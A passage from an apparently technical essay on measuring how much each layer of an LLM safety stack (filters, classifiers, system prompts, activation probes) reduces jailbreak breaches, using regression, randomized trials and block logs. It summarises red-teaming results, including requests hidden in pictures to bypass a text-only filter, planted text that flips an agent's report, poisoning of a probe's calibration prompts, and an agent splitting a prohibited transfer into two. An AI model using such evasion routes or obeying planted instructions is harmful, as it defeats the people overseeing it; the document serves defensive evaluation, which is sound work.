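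In one of Pratap and colleagues' results, the effect of the defense cannot be separated from the effect of the attack. They tested most of their defenses on a fixed set of 100 public jailbreak prompts, which had an average breach rate of 13.3% without any defense. A sixth defense, a monitor that watches whole conversations, had a breach rate of 42.1%. But they tested the monitor only on attacks spread over several messages, and never ran those attacks without it. They warn that the two rates are not comparable, though the same table lists the monitor as 28.8 points worse than no defense. In a regression, the columns for the monitor and for multi-message attacks would be identical, so no analysis of these results could show whether the monitor helped.

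### Random assignment and identical inputs

The most reliable remedy is to assign configurations at random. If a coin toss decides whether an attempt meets the output classifier, strong attacks will be equally common with and without it, apart from chance differences. This works even if nobody measures attack strength or knows that it matters. With equal numbers of weak and strong attacks, the example gives breach rates of 35% without the classifier and 14% with it.

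Randomization should normally be by account or by tester, not by message, because an attacker who gets a new random configuration with every message can retry until the weaker one comes up. The method also assumes that the groups don't affect each other, which fails if someone finds a jailbreak in the less protected group and shares it with users in the other. Attackers may also behave differently once every account has the classifier, so the effect measured during the trial may not hold afterward.

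Few developers would switch off a biological-weapons classifier for randomly chosen members of the public. They could instead randomize between two thresholds they consider equally acceptable, or assign hired testers to configurations at random. Assigning testers at random also stops the most skilled ones from choosing the hardest target.

Testers can remove differences between attacks by sending identical prompts to every configuration. This holds behavior, wording and effort constant, and allows the precise paired comparisons described earlier. It assumes that the prompts do not favor one of the configurations. Prompts found by attacking an unprotected model tend to make the classifier look good, because the attackers had no reason to avoid it. Prompts developed against the classifier have the opposite bias. Alotaibi and Ahmed pooled the prompts from all eight searches, one for each safeguard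 and one for the bare model, and ran all 800 on every configuration, though the variety of the pool was still limited by the variety of the searches.

A model can respond differently to the same prompt even with random sampling turned off. When Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 prompts under the original settings, without sampling, 6.3% of the responses changed. The likely cause is rounding, which can vary with the other prompts in the same batch and change which of two nearly tied words the model picks. Some disagreement between two configurations is therefore noise, even in this design.

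### Adjusting logs that already exist

If an experiment is impossible, the analyst can use stratification, which means dividing past attempts into groups of similar strength and comparing configurations within each group. To get a single figure, the analyst then averages the results across groups using the same mix of attacks for both configurations, though the figure depends on the mix chosen.

| Mix of attacks | Breach rate without the classifier | Breach rate with the classifier |
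|---|---|---|
| 90% weak | 15% | 6% |
| Half weak, half strong | 35% | 14% |
| 90% strong | 55% | 22% |

The classifier prevents 9 breaches per 100 attempts on the milder traffic and 33 on the harsher traffic it mostly receives. Both figures are correct, but a developer who wants to know how much the classifier protects the current product should use the second.

Stratification works only if the groups capture the differences that matter and every group contains attempts from both configurations. The analyst must also measure attack strength by something the defense cannot influence. Counting an attack as strong because it succeeded would define the groups by the outcome. The number of tries is also a poor measure, because a block may prompt an attacker to try again, which would let the classifier move attackers into the persistent group. Better measures are the attack family, the account's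 history before the attempt, or the prompt's success rate on a separate reference model.

When there are too many groups for a table, a regression can adjust for them instead. A term for each behavior adjusts for some requests being harder than others, although someone has to sort free-form traffic into behaviors first. A term for each week adjusts for attacks improving over time. This approach assumes that effects add up on the chosen scale. The week terms also don't help if the developer turns on the classifier for every product on the day a new model arrives.

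Staggered releases are more informative. If product A gets the classifier in March and product B gets it in June, then in April and May both products face the same general trend in attacks, but only A has the classifier. The comparison assumes that attacks on the two products would have changed in the same way without the classifier. It would exaggerate the classifier's benefit if attackers gave up on A and moved to B. For any such analysis, the developer needs a dated record of each component's version and settings, since Anthropic's two-day change shows that a model's name is not enough to identify what was deployed.

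### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

None of these adjustments can correct for a factor that nobody recorded. Hahn and colleagues say that any thorough regression analysis of causes should include a sensitivity analysis, which tests how far the conclusion depends on its assumptions. For an unrecorded factor, the simplest version calculates how strong the factor would have to be to overturn the result.

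Suppose some hidden trait of an attack, such as an expert author, multiplies the breach rate by g in every configuration. Let p₁ be the share of attempts with that trait when the component is on, and p₀ the share when it is off. Then

observed ratio of breach rates = true ratio × [1 + (g − 1)p₁] / [1 + (g − 1)p₀]

In the reversal example, strong attacks succeed six times as often as weak ones, so g is 6. With p₁ at 0.9 and p₀ at 0.1, the fraction is 5.5/1.5, or 3.67. Multiplying it by the true ratio of 0.4 gives 1.47, which is 22% divided by 15%.

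An analyst who sees only the pooled rates can use the formula to check whether the apparent harm is plausible. With g at 6 and p₀ at 0.1, a useless classifier would produce the same 1.47 ratio if strong attacks made up 24% of the attempts on the product that uses it. A difference between 10% and 24% is modest for two products with different users, so the pooled rates are poor evidence of harm.

The analyst can also use the formula to test a favorable result. Suppose stratifying by attack strength gives the ratio of 0.4, but a critic suggests that another unrecorded trait explains the remaining difference. If that trait also multiplied the breach rate by six, a useless classifier could produce the same ratio if, for example, the trait were present in 10% of attempts with the classifier in place and 55% of attempts without it. If the trait only tripled the breach rate, and the 10% figure stayed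 the same, the trait would have to be present in every attempt without the classifier to produce the same ratio.

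## When components change each other's effect

Random assignment makes comparisons between configurations fair, but a component's effect can still vary from one configuration to another. A regression with one coefficient per component estimates each component's average effect across the tested configurations. That average can be far from the component's effect in the stack a developer runs, and sometimes it has the opposite sign.

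### How a system prompt can weaken an output classifier

Suppose 1,000 attacks on a bare model produce 500 harmful answers, of which 300 are blatant and 200 are veiled in fiction or code words. An output classifier catches 95% of the blatant answers and half of the veiled ones, so 115 get through. The developer then adds a system prompt that makes the model refuse 90% of the blatant requests but only 10% of the veiled ones. The model now writes 30 blatant answers and 180 veiled ones, and the classifier misses about 92 of them.

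| System prompt | Output classifier | Breach rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 50% | 0 |
| On | Off | 21% | −1.32 |
| Off | On | 11.5% | −2.04 |
| On | On | 9.2% | −2.30 |

The same classifier stops 77% of harmful answers without the system prompt but only 56% with it, because the prompt has already prevented the answers that were easiest to catch. Adding the two separate effects gives a predicted breach rate of 3.3% for the full stack, but the true rate is nearly three times that.

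### Adding pairwise terms

The usual remedy is to give each pair of components a term of its own:

log-odds of a breach = b₀ + Σ bᵢxᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

The second sum runs over all pairs, and the terms for base model, attack family and behavior stay as before. The product xᵢxⱼ is 1 only when both components are on. In the example, c is +1.07, which means that the prompt and the classifier together achieve less than their separate coefficients predict. (A little over a third of that figure comes from the log-odds scale, not from the change in the answers.)

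Pairwise terms change the meaning of the other coefficients. The classifier's b of −2.04 is its effect on the bare model. Its effect in a particular stack is b plus the c for its pairing with each other component that is on. With the system prompt on, the effect is −0.97. An analyst should therefore not compare a component's b with its coefficient from a fit without pairwise terms.

For k components there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so three components have 3 pairs, seven have 21 and ten have 45. Including single components and groups of every size gives 2^k − 1 terms, or 127 for seven components. If each component's effect can also differ between base models, there are another 35 terms for seven components and six models. With only single components and pairs, seven components require 29 coefficients (one constant, 7 individual effects and 21 pair effects), so the data must cover at least 29 configurations.

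Few tests are large enough to estimate that many terms freely. The analyst can instead use two penalties, one for single effects and a heavier one for pairs, and minimize

−log-likelihood + (λ₁/2) Σ b² + (λ₂/2) Σ c²

For example, an analyst might set λ₁ at 0.1 and λ₂ at 4. This λ₂ assumes that pair interactions have a standard deviation of only 0.5 in log-odds. If the unpenalized estimate for a pair has a standard error of s, the fit shrinks the estimate to roughly 1/(1 + λ₂s²) of its value. With 100 attempts on each of the four configurations above, the estimate would average 0.47 instead of 1.07. It would average 0.95 with 1,000 attempts on each and 1.06 with 10,000. The penalty therefore prevents a small test from producing a large interaction by luck but still lets a large test reveal a real interaction.

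The drawback is that, in a small test, the fit shifts the suppressed part of the interaction into the single effects. The model still predicts too few breaches for the full stack.

The penalty can differ between pairs. Components that rewrite prompts or change how the model generates its answer have more ways to interact than filters that only pass or block text. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran their seven safeguards on 800 shared attack prompts against Vicuna, their weaker model. Four of the seven left the model's own answer in place at least 770 times, so they had little chance to interact with other components. An analyst can reasonably put a lighter penalty on pairs in which both components alter the model's behavior, as long as the analyst chooses those pairs before looking at the results.

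### Attacking the assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked several safeguards together and compared the results with a prediction from separate tests. Their prediction is the share of behaviors for which the attack breached every safeguard in the stack when each was tested alone.

| Stack on Vicuna | Measured breach rate | Predicted from separate tests | Best single member |
|---|---|---|---|
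| All seven safeguards | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Six, without the guard model | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Improbable-text filter and odd-token check | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Two probes on the model's activations | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| One probe and the system prompt | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Odd-token check and vote over altered copies | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The six-layer stack had a breach rate of 0.573, compared with a predicted 0.473 and 0.647 for its best layer alone. Adding the other five layers therefore lowered the rate by 7 percentage points, instead of the 17 predicted from the separate tests. No pair of layers had a lower breach rate than its stronger layer alone. On the stricter model, Llama-2, the six-layer stack had a breach rate of 0.063, compared with a predicted 0.013 and 0.053 for the system prompt alone.

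Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute these gaps to interactions between the members, but much of the gap probably arises because their attack is a random search that misses some behaviors by chance. The prediction counts only behaviors that the search breached every time, so each extra run lowers it, even if the extra safeguard does nothing. For instance, the improbable-text filter and the odd-token check blocked none of the final prompts from the searches against them, yet the prediction for that pair is 7 points below the measured rate.

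The same thing would happen with no safeguards. If two undefended runs each breached 74% of behaviors, with the correlation that Alotaibi and Ahmed measured, both would succeed on only about 67% of behaviors. By a rough calculation from their mixed model, six undefended runs would all succeed on about 48%, almost exactly the prediction for the six-layer stack.

An additive regression predicts a different breach rate because it adds up each safeguard's difference from the bare model, measured in log-odds. The six differences together give a rate of 0.64, somewhat higher than the measured 0.573 (95% interval 0.51 to 0.62). The error in a sum of six small differences could easily explain that gap. So the experiment is a good reason to attack the assembled stack before deploying it, but weak evidence that these safeguards interfere with each other in stopping attacks.

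The evidence from harmless requests is much stronger because it involves no search. If every safeguard were a pure veto, the stack would refuse only the 60 of 100 prompts that at least one safeguard refuses alone. It refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard refused alone, and the totals were identical in all three runs. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts, the stack refused 398, compared with about 360 for the safeguards separately.

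The stack without the guard model still refused 82 of the 100 prompts, against 56 for its members, so the guard model is not the main cause. Alotaibi and Ahmed point to the system prompt and the vote over altered copies, both of which act on the model's generation. The system prompt makes the model more likely to refuse each altered copy, and the vote produces a refusal when the model refuses most of the copies. They did not test those two together without the other safeguards, which would be the obvious next experiment.

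### The same prompt on five models

A component's effect can also depend on the base model. In *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, Huang and Deng (2026) gave five open models a logic solver's correct verdict to report to a user. An attacker planted text in the material beside the verdict to make the model report the opposite. The defense was a hardened system prompt that told the model to distrust that material and rely on the verdict.

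| Base model | Attack success without the hardened prompt | With it | Drop in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.28 | 0.01 | 27 | −3.7 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.91 | 0.26 | 65 | −3.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.81 | 0.14 | 67 | −3.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.53 | 0.06 | 47 | −2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.54 | 0.24 | 30 | −1.3 |

Some of this variation depends on the scale. Qwen shows the smallest drop in percentage points and the largest in log-odds, though the log-odds figure is based on about one successful attack in 96. The difference between Llama and DeepSeek-R1 does not depend on the scale. The two models began at almost the same rate, but Llama ended at four times DeepSeek-R1's rate, so the prompt's effect on them differs on any scale.

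A regression can allow for this by giving component i an effect of bᵢ + dᵢₘ on base model m. The analyst either penalizes the d's separately or has the software estimate how widely they vary. In this case the average effect is −2.9, with a standard deviation of 0.9 between models. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about −4.0 to −1.7. But a developer about to use the prompt on a sixth model needs the prediction interval for one new model, which runs from −5.7 to −0.1, or from near-complete protection to almost none.

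The prompt's effect also varied with the attack. A planted note saying the warning did not apply succeeded 43% of the time against the hardened prompt, compared with 14% for attacks that did not mention the warning.

Larger models show a similar pattern in a different kind of test. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored six models on 580 tasks that required using software tools. About a third of the tasks included obstacles such as planted instructions or missing data. Adding safety instructions to the system prompt raised the share of tasks done correctly by 5.5 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5, and lowered it by 0.3 points for GPT-5.2 Pro. The 0.3-point drop is fewer than two tasks out of 580, so it is not evidence of harm.

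Separate checks on each tool call helped all six models, by 2.8 to 7.7 points. This suggests external checks carry over between models better than instructions do. However, Naik and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 both to run the checks and to judge the results, which may have favored the checks.

### Detectors that depend on the old model

A filter that examines only the text of a request gives the same result whichever model it protects. The result of a probe on the model's activations can change when the model is updated, because the new version produces different activations for the same request.

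In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model without adjusting anything. They ran 18 such tests on 16 public model updates. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

AUC, the usual measure of a detector's quality, barely reflected the problem, changing by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 tests. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if an update raises every score by the same amount, even though more of the harmless prompts then cross the threshold. If the scores are normally distributed, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 15%.

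The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine tests. In the other nine, it at least doubled in two and fell by half or more in one. The two groups differed in both the type of update and the format of the prompts, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

Shire and Kim reset the probe's threshold using stored harmless prompts, which returned the false-alarm rate to its target in the first nine tests without any new labels. The stored prompts need protection, though, because when the researchers replaced 1% of them with harmful prompts chosen to score highly, the reset probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. In the regression, a probe on an updated model should count as a new component until someone has reset and retested it.

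### Defenses that backfire

On identical prompts found by attacking the bare model, the vote over altered copies changed the log-odds of a breach by −0.99 on Vicuna and by +0.15 on Llama-2, though the Llama-2 change could be chance. A single coefficient that averaged the two, at −0.4, would be wrong for both models.

The vote could plausibly do harm. It relies on character changes breaking an attack, so that most copies get a refusal. If the model's refusals are more fragile than the attack, most copies get a harmful answer instead, and the vote returns one of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed report that, in separate searches, Llama-2 refused 70 of 100 attack prompts without the vote and 4 of 100 with it. The prompts differed between the searches, so these counts fit this explanation but do not prove it. The vote still stopped every attack that used a fixed machine-made suffix, the kind of attack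 it was designed for.

*SoK* measures backfire directly, as the share of prompts that get a safe answer without a defense and a harmful one with it. The worst result was for rpo, a defense that adds automatically tuned safety text to the prompt. It turned 17.7% of attack attempts from safe to harmful and about 14.5% from harmful to safe, so attack success rose by 3.2 points. An output filter that can only block or pass answers had a backfire rate of 1% or less, which gives a rough idea of the measurement noise.

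The small average increase in attack success with rpo combines much larger effects in both directions. Adding rpo lowered the success of two attacks by 36 points each and raised the success of four others by 15 to 26 points. On a second grader's labels, rpo reduced attack success by an average of 0.8 points, with an interval that included zero. Whether rpo is harmful overall therefore depends on the grader and the mix of attacks, but on the first grader's labels, a developer who faces one of those four attacks would be better off without it.

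### When the average effect is close to zero

Another large study, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through each of three scaffolds, which are programs that organize a model's work into several steps or calls. Across 60,112 scored responses, the choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variance in the results, and the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%.

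Scaffolds can matter a lot even if they explain little of the variance, because share of variance is a poor measure of importance when outcomes are yes or no and one of them is rare. If half of the attempts met an input filter that cut the breach rate from 1% to 0.2%, the filter would explain less than 0.3% of the variance in breaches.

The 0.5% figure also leaves out the differences between models. One scaffold, called map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends each part to a separate call of the model and then combines the answers. It lowered safety scores by 7.3 points on average. On a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, it lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8 points. The main regression has only one term per scaffold, so it can't represent effects that differ between models. Letting each scaffold's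 effect vary by model takes 15 more terms. Gringras concludes that developers need to test each configuration separately.

Part of the difference may come from the benchmark. The questions were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split a question up. Gringras found that switching the same questions between multiple-choice and open-ended formats could change scores by 5 to 20 points. Opus and Llama may therefore differ in how well they answer without the options, not only in how readily they flatter users. In the scaffold most like a safeguard, a second model call reviewed each answer for safety and accuracy, which lowered scores by an average of 0.8 points.

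### Complementary teammates in basketball

Sports analysts have had the same argument about player ratings. *Measuring individual worker output in a complementary team setting* (Ghimire, Ehrlich and Sanders, 2020) compares a team's success to a pie. Adjusted plus-minus ratings divide the pie among the players, but a good player may also make the pie bigger, and then everyone's slice grows. If so, a player's rating will change when they join a better team.

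The test used 2,852 player-seasons between 2013 and 2019 and a published rating based on ridge regression. More than a third of players typically changed teams within two years, so the same player often appeared with different teammates. When the average rating of a player's teammates rose by one point, the player's own rating rose by 0.17 points in one analysis and 0.66 in another. The second analysis used the teammates' ratings from the previous season to rule out the player's own influence on them.

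Ridge ratings predicted later games in tests by Sill and by Watts and colleagues, although mostly with familiar teammates. Ghimire and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the ratings are unsuitable for predicting results outside the data that produced them. The cause is also uncertain. Ridge regression shares credit among players who often appear together, so a player with better teammates would get some of their credit even if nobody helped anyone else play better.

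A component usually contributes less when the rest of its stack is strong, because components overlap in the attacks they block. A developer who moves a filter from a weak stack to a strong one can expect its contribution in percentage points to fall.

One reply to the criticism is to rate combinations as well as individuals. Josephs and Upton add a column for each pair of players in their invented five-player game, raising the number of columns from 5 to 15. Player B, who ranked third with a ridge rating of 0.35, moves up to second without any new games and almost ties with A, at 0.253 to A's 0.254. With 15 columns and only five lineups, the ratings depend heavily on the penalty.

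Their other proposal adds rows instead of columns. It represents the team as a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join more than two players. Every smaller group that appeared gets a row with its combined record, such as +3 in three minutes for A and C together. The number of columns stays at five, which makes the method practical for trios and larger groups. However, the new rows reuse the same minutes and add no new evidence. Other models that Josephs and Upton review give each lineup its own parameter, or divide its record into parts due to individuals, pairs and larger groups.

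Zhou and Guan point out that such models can be used to answer three different questions: whether players who shared the court did better than the sum of their ratings, how well a given lineup will play, and what would change if the coach used it. The first requires defining exactly how the sum is calculated. Shrinking the ratings reduces noise but doesn't show that they will stay accurate with new teammates. Zhou and Guan suggest fitting a model before a player changes teams and checking its predictions afterwards. A developer could do the same whenever a filter moves to a new base model.

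### When one number per component is enough

A single coefficient still sometimes predicts very well. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's main test, the guard model alone cut Vicuna's breach rate from 0.74 to 0.03, a factor of about 25. Dividing the six-layer stack's rate of 0.573 by the same factor predicts 0.023 for all seven safeguards, which matches the measured rate. The close match is partly luck, since both low rates are based on fewer than ten breaches in 300 attempts. But if a component blocks nearly everything it receives, its effect can't vary much with the rest of the stack. This holds only if the attacks stay the same, and the guard model did almost nothing against the second attack family.

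An additive model is also a sensible way to screen many components with relatively few tests. It can identify components that have no visible effect anywhere and help evaluators choose which untested stacks to try first. In a balanced factorial test, each coefficient is the component's average effect over the configurations tested, even when components interact. That average is useful to someone who will run many of those configurations, such as a company with one filter in front of a dozen products. For a single product, the component's effect in that product's own stack is more useful.

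An average is good enough when the component's effect varies too little to change the decision at hand. If a filter lowers the log-odds of a breach by between 2 and 3 in every stack and on every model tested, reporting an average change of −2.5 loses little. If the change ranges from −3 to +0.5, the filter needs a separate figure for each base model or attack family, and a test on any new one before release.

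## What records from each layer add

Every estimate so far has used only the final outcome of each attack. A developer who runs the stack can usually also record which component stopped each failed attempt. With this block log, the developer can answer questions that can't be answered by any regression on outcomes from a single configuration. But counting each component's blocks gives far too much credit to whichever component acts first.

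### Counting blocks

In the four-component example, the bare model has a breach rate of 0.50, and the system prompt, input filter and output classifier multiply it by 0.8, 0.2 and 0.25 respectively. If the input filter blocks the same share of attempts whether or not they would have succeeded, 1,000 attempts produce this log.

| Stage | Attempts that reach it | Stopped there | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
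| Input filter | 1,000 | 800 | 0.20 |
| Base model with system prompt | 200 | 120 | 0.40 |
| Output classifier | 80 | 60 | 0.25 |
| None (breach) | 20 | – | – |

From outcomes alone, the developer would know only that 20 attempts succeeded. The log can also distinguish stacks with the same breach rate. The two stacks described at the outset both had a 1% breach rate, but one's filter passed half of all attacks and the other's passed a tenth. In 1,000 attempts, the log would record 500 blocked by the first filter and 900 by the second.

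Counting stops overstates how much more the filter matters than the classifier. The filter made 82% of the 980 stops in the table and the classifier made 6%, but removing the filter would add 80 breaches and removing the classifier would add 60. Of the 800 requests the filter blocked, the model would have refused 480, and the classifier would have caught 240 of the other 320. No layer comes after the classifier, so removing it would add one breach for each of its 60 blocks, provided all 60 answers were harmful.

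Most of this gap comes from the order in which the components act. If the system scored each request at the start but applied the filter's verdict last, the model would stop 600 attempts, the classifier 300 and the filter 80. The filter's count would fall by 90%, although the components and the 20 breaches would be the same.

Neither log shows any blocks by the system prompt, because the prompt works through the model's refusals. The model stopped 120 of the 200 attempts that reached it. It would have stopped 100 without the prompt, but the developer needs a second run without the prompt to learn this.

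### Running every detector silently

Shadow deployment is a standard way for engineers to observe a detector without letting it act. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes it as running a new model in parallel with the live system without affecting it. In a silent test of a whole stack, the input filter scores each request but blocks nothing, the base model answers every request, and the output classifier scores every answer. Assuming the classifier flags only harmful answers, the records for the same 1,000 attempts would be as follows.

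| Base model's response | Both detectors flag it | Filter only | Classifier only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 240 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Refusal or harmless answer | 0 | 480 | 0 | 120 |

This one run gives the number of breaches for four configurations: 20 with both detectors on, 100 without the filter, 80 without the classifier and 400 without either. It also shows that 480 of the filter's 800 flags were on requests the model would not have answered harmfully anyway.

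The method works only for components that pass or block text. Changing the system prompt or base model would change the answers, so each version needs its own run. Silent running also produces harmful answers that no user should see. On public traffic, a developer could keep the filter on and send copies of blocked requests through the rest of the stack offline, but this would not show how the attacker would have continued the conversation. The results probably overstate how well a detector would do once attackers adapt, because the prompts were not written to evade it.

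Silent runs also help find false alarms. *SECUREVENT* (2026), which covers security monitoring for distributed software, recommends starting this way so that operators can compare alerts with real incidents. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a detector for a production AI agent wrongly flagged a repeated star-rating field on its first day. About ten content sources shared that field, so the false alarm would have recurred daily. The developers fixed the rule the same day, and the detector then ran for 26 days without flagging anything. That is good evidence that it rarely raises false alarms, but little evidence of how many real failures it would catch.

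A parallel test should include the bare model. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran their 800 shared prompts on Vicuna, the improbable-text filter and one of the two activation probes blocked nothing, so their outcomes on every prompt matched each other's and the bare model's.

### The guardrail-share study

Zhang and colleagues used block records to measure what share of a system's refusals came from its input filter. When the filter blocks a request, the system returns a fixed message and the model never receives the request, so a response can't be both a filter block and a model refusal. They counted blocks by searching for the exact message, then had a language model identify refusals among the other responses. Anyone who has stored the responses from an earlier test can do the same without querying the system again.

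Their main test put WildGuard, a filter that reads only text, in front of two open models that accept images, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. They disguised harmful requests as either an unfinished computer program or a problem in formal logic, and ran 100 requests for each combination of model and disguise. The table below also includes both models' results on the picture test described earlier. The filter's share is the number of requests it blocked divided by all refusals, including its own.

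| What the filter read | Filter blocks per 100 | Model refusals per 100 | Filter's share | Fall in harmful answers per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request in a picture | 0 | 91 or 36, depending on the model | 0% | 1 |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% | 9–20 |
| The original request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% | 38–59 |

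(The fall of 1 in the first row is noise, since the filter blocked nothing.)

The filter's share of the credit depended on what it could read, even though the filter itself didn't change. An attacker can reduce that share to 0% by putting the request in a picture. The filter also passed 200 harmless requests sent as pictures, so it failed because it never received the pictures, not because it misjudged them.

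The 99% arose because the evaluators gave the filter the original request, which no deployed filter could read, while the model still received the disguised one. Zhang and colleagues warn that this mistake is easy to make because some test software stores the original request next to the disguised one, or has only one field for both. They audited other researchers' code and did not find a published result that this mistake had inflated.

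They devised the analysis after collecting the data, which is normally a reason for caution. To check it, they registered predictions and confirmed them on 20 new combinations of test conditions. Collecting all the data again gave almost the same block counts, with 28 to 30 for the disguised requests and 98 for the originals.

Zhang and colleagues' warning that the share divides the refusals a system emits, not the harm it prevents, applies to all of these figures. The share is also meaningful only for components that block, because a defense that rewrites the prompt leaves no message to count.

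### Blocks that prevent nothing

The value of a block depends on what would have happened without it. When Zhang and colleagues sent the 100 harmful requests as plain text, WildGuard blocked all of them on both models. Harmful answers fell from 45 to 0 on Pixtral, but only from 5 to 0 on InternVL3, which refused most of the requests by itself. Another filter, Llama Guard 3, blocked 81 requests on each model, which cut harmful answers from 45 to 9 on Pixtral but prevented none of the 5 on InternVL3.

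Alotaibi and Ahmed found an even larger gap on Llama-2, the stricter of their two models. A probe on the model's middle-layer activations blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts, yet its outcomes correlated at 0.965 with those of the bare model.

That correlation can be converted into an effect on breaches. If a component can only block, every breach that happens with it on would also have happened with it off. In that case,

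correlation² = (odds of a breach with the component) / (odds without it)

On Vicuna, where the study reports both breach rates, this formula reproduces the probe's correlation of 0.942. On Llama-2, squaring 0.965 gives 0.93, so the probe reduced the odds of a breach by 7%, a coefficient of −0.07. Whatever the bare model's breach rate, that is at most 14 fewer breaches in 800 prompts. At least 500 of the 514 blocks therefore stopped prompts that would have failed without the probe.

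The odd-token check blocked only 295 of the same prompts, far fewer than the probe, but its correlation with the bare model was 0.520. Squaring that gives 0.27, or a coefficient of −1.31. An engineer who ranked the two by number of blocks would keep the probe and drop the check, which is the wrong choice for these prompts. Both figures come from a single run, so their exact values are uncertain, but the gap is very large.

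For 48 of 100 behaviors, the search aimed at the probe found no prompt that could get past it. The search against Llama-2 alone had breached only one of those 48, so the probe's blocks were mostly wasted on behaviors that the model already refused.

A log can also credit a component with blocks that contradicted its verdict. In the gateway that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş tested, 7,453 borderline inputs went to a classifier, and the gateway blocked all but 12 of them. The classifier had labeled 1,330 of the blocked inputs "benign", but the gateway blocked them by default. The log should therefore record each component's verdict separately from the system's action.

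Even accurate verdicts had little effect in that position. When the researchers put a much stronger classifier there, only 16 of 25,000 decisions changed. The same classifier changed 1,015 decisions at an earlier stage, where its scores also determined which inputs went on to later checks.

### Attempted and completed harm

For AI agents, which act through software tools, records can separate what the model tried to do from what happened. In *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, Han (2026) recorded all traffic between the agent software and the language model. The attacks were designed to make the agent install a program that would later leak files. Han ran three attacks 20 times each on every combination of three agent programs and five models, for 900 attempts in total.

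The model refused 451 attempts and began complying with another 124 before stopping on its own. The agent software blocked 82 more after the model had complied, and 243 succeeded. Those 82 blocks are 9% of all attempts but 25% of the 325 that got past the model. The 25% figure is the better measure of how well the software blocks what reaches it.

| Agent program | Model refused | Began, then stopped by the model or the software | Succeeded |
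|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 69% | 19% | 12% |
| OpenClaw | 35% | 41% | 24% |
| Claude Code | 46% | 9% | 45% |

Attack success alone would rank OpenClaw as safer than Claude Code without showing why. The models refused less often in OpenClaw, so its advantage came entirely from attacks that stopped after they had begun. Someone trying to improve OpenClaw would look first at refusals, while Claude Code has more room to improve at stopping attacks already under way.

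All three programs used the same five models, so the differences in refusals come from the software around the models. Hermes adds a header to messages from other agents, warning that the sender is untrusted. A log attributes any resulting refusals to the model, so the header, like a system prompt, gets no credit. Han added and removed labels in tests and found that marking untrusted content helped models recognize attacks. The percentages are not estimates of real-world risk, because Han designed the attacks to produce a spread of outcomes.

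In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked agents to move money in a simulated bank that prohibited transfers above $1,000. The requests were ordinary tasks, not attacks. When a task required arithmetic first, Llama 3.1 attempted a prohibited transfer in 82% of cases and completed one in 41%.

The two figures come from separate runs, so they don't show that a guardrail stopped half of the violations. Yu and colleagues counted attempts with blocking on and completed violations with blocking off. Prohibited transfers should normally go through when nothing blocks them, so either the model behaved differently in the two sets of runs or some attempts failed for other reasons. In one example, the model tried to send $2,000 at once with blocking on, but sent two payments of $1,000 with blocking off. Measuring what a block prevents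 requires recording the attempt and comparing it with what the same attempt would have done unblocked. The 82% is still useful for judging the base model, because a count of completed transfers with blocking on would omit the blocked attempts.

### Putting the records into the regression

The simplest way to use a block log is to fit a separate logistic regression for each stage, using only the attempts that reached it. The outcomes are whether the filter passed the request, whether the model wrote a harmful answer, and whether the classifier passed that answer. The base model and system prompt enter only the second regression, while attack family and behavior can enter all three. Multiplying the three predicted probabilities gives the breach rate, as in the earlier model that followed the structure of the stack. Here, though, the log supplies data on each probability separately, even if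 the developer never switches off a layer.

In the 1,000-attempt example, the three shares passed are 0.20, 0.40 and 0.25. On a natural log scale, their standard errors are about 0.06, 0.09 and 0.19. These combine to a standard error of 0.22 for the breach rate, the same as the 20 breaches alone would give. The records from each layer therefore split the breach rate into parts without making the total more precise. They also let the developer use the same attacks to predict the effect of removing the classifier. Because 80 harmful answers reached it, the predicted breach rate without it is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 6.3% to 9.7%.

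Predicting what happens without the filter is much harder. The model answered a 0.40 share of requests harmfully, but that share comes from the 200 requests the filter passed, and the 800 it blocked may have been more blatant. If the model would have answered only 10% of the blocked requests harmfully, removing the filter would add 800 × 0.10 × 0.25, or 20 breaches, instead of the 80 predicted from the 0.40 share. The block log would be identical in both cases. Terms for attack family and behavior help only if they account for the difference between blocked and passed requests.

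To settle this, the developer could draw 100 of the 800 blocked requests at random and send them to the model offline. Around 40 harmful answers would support the first estimate, and around 10 would support the second.

With a full silent run, the developer can work out each attempt's outcome for every on-off combination of the detectors. Two detectors give four rows per attempt, which can go into the original regression. Those rows are not independent, so any resampling should again be by behavior. The developer still has to vary the base model and system prompt between runs. The results apply only to the prompts tested, so they do not replace an attack on the assembled stack.

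### When only the final outcome is available

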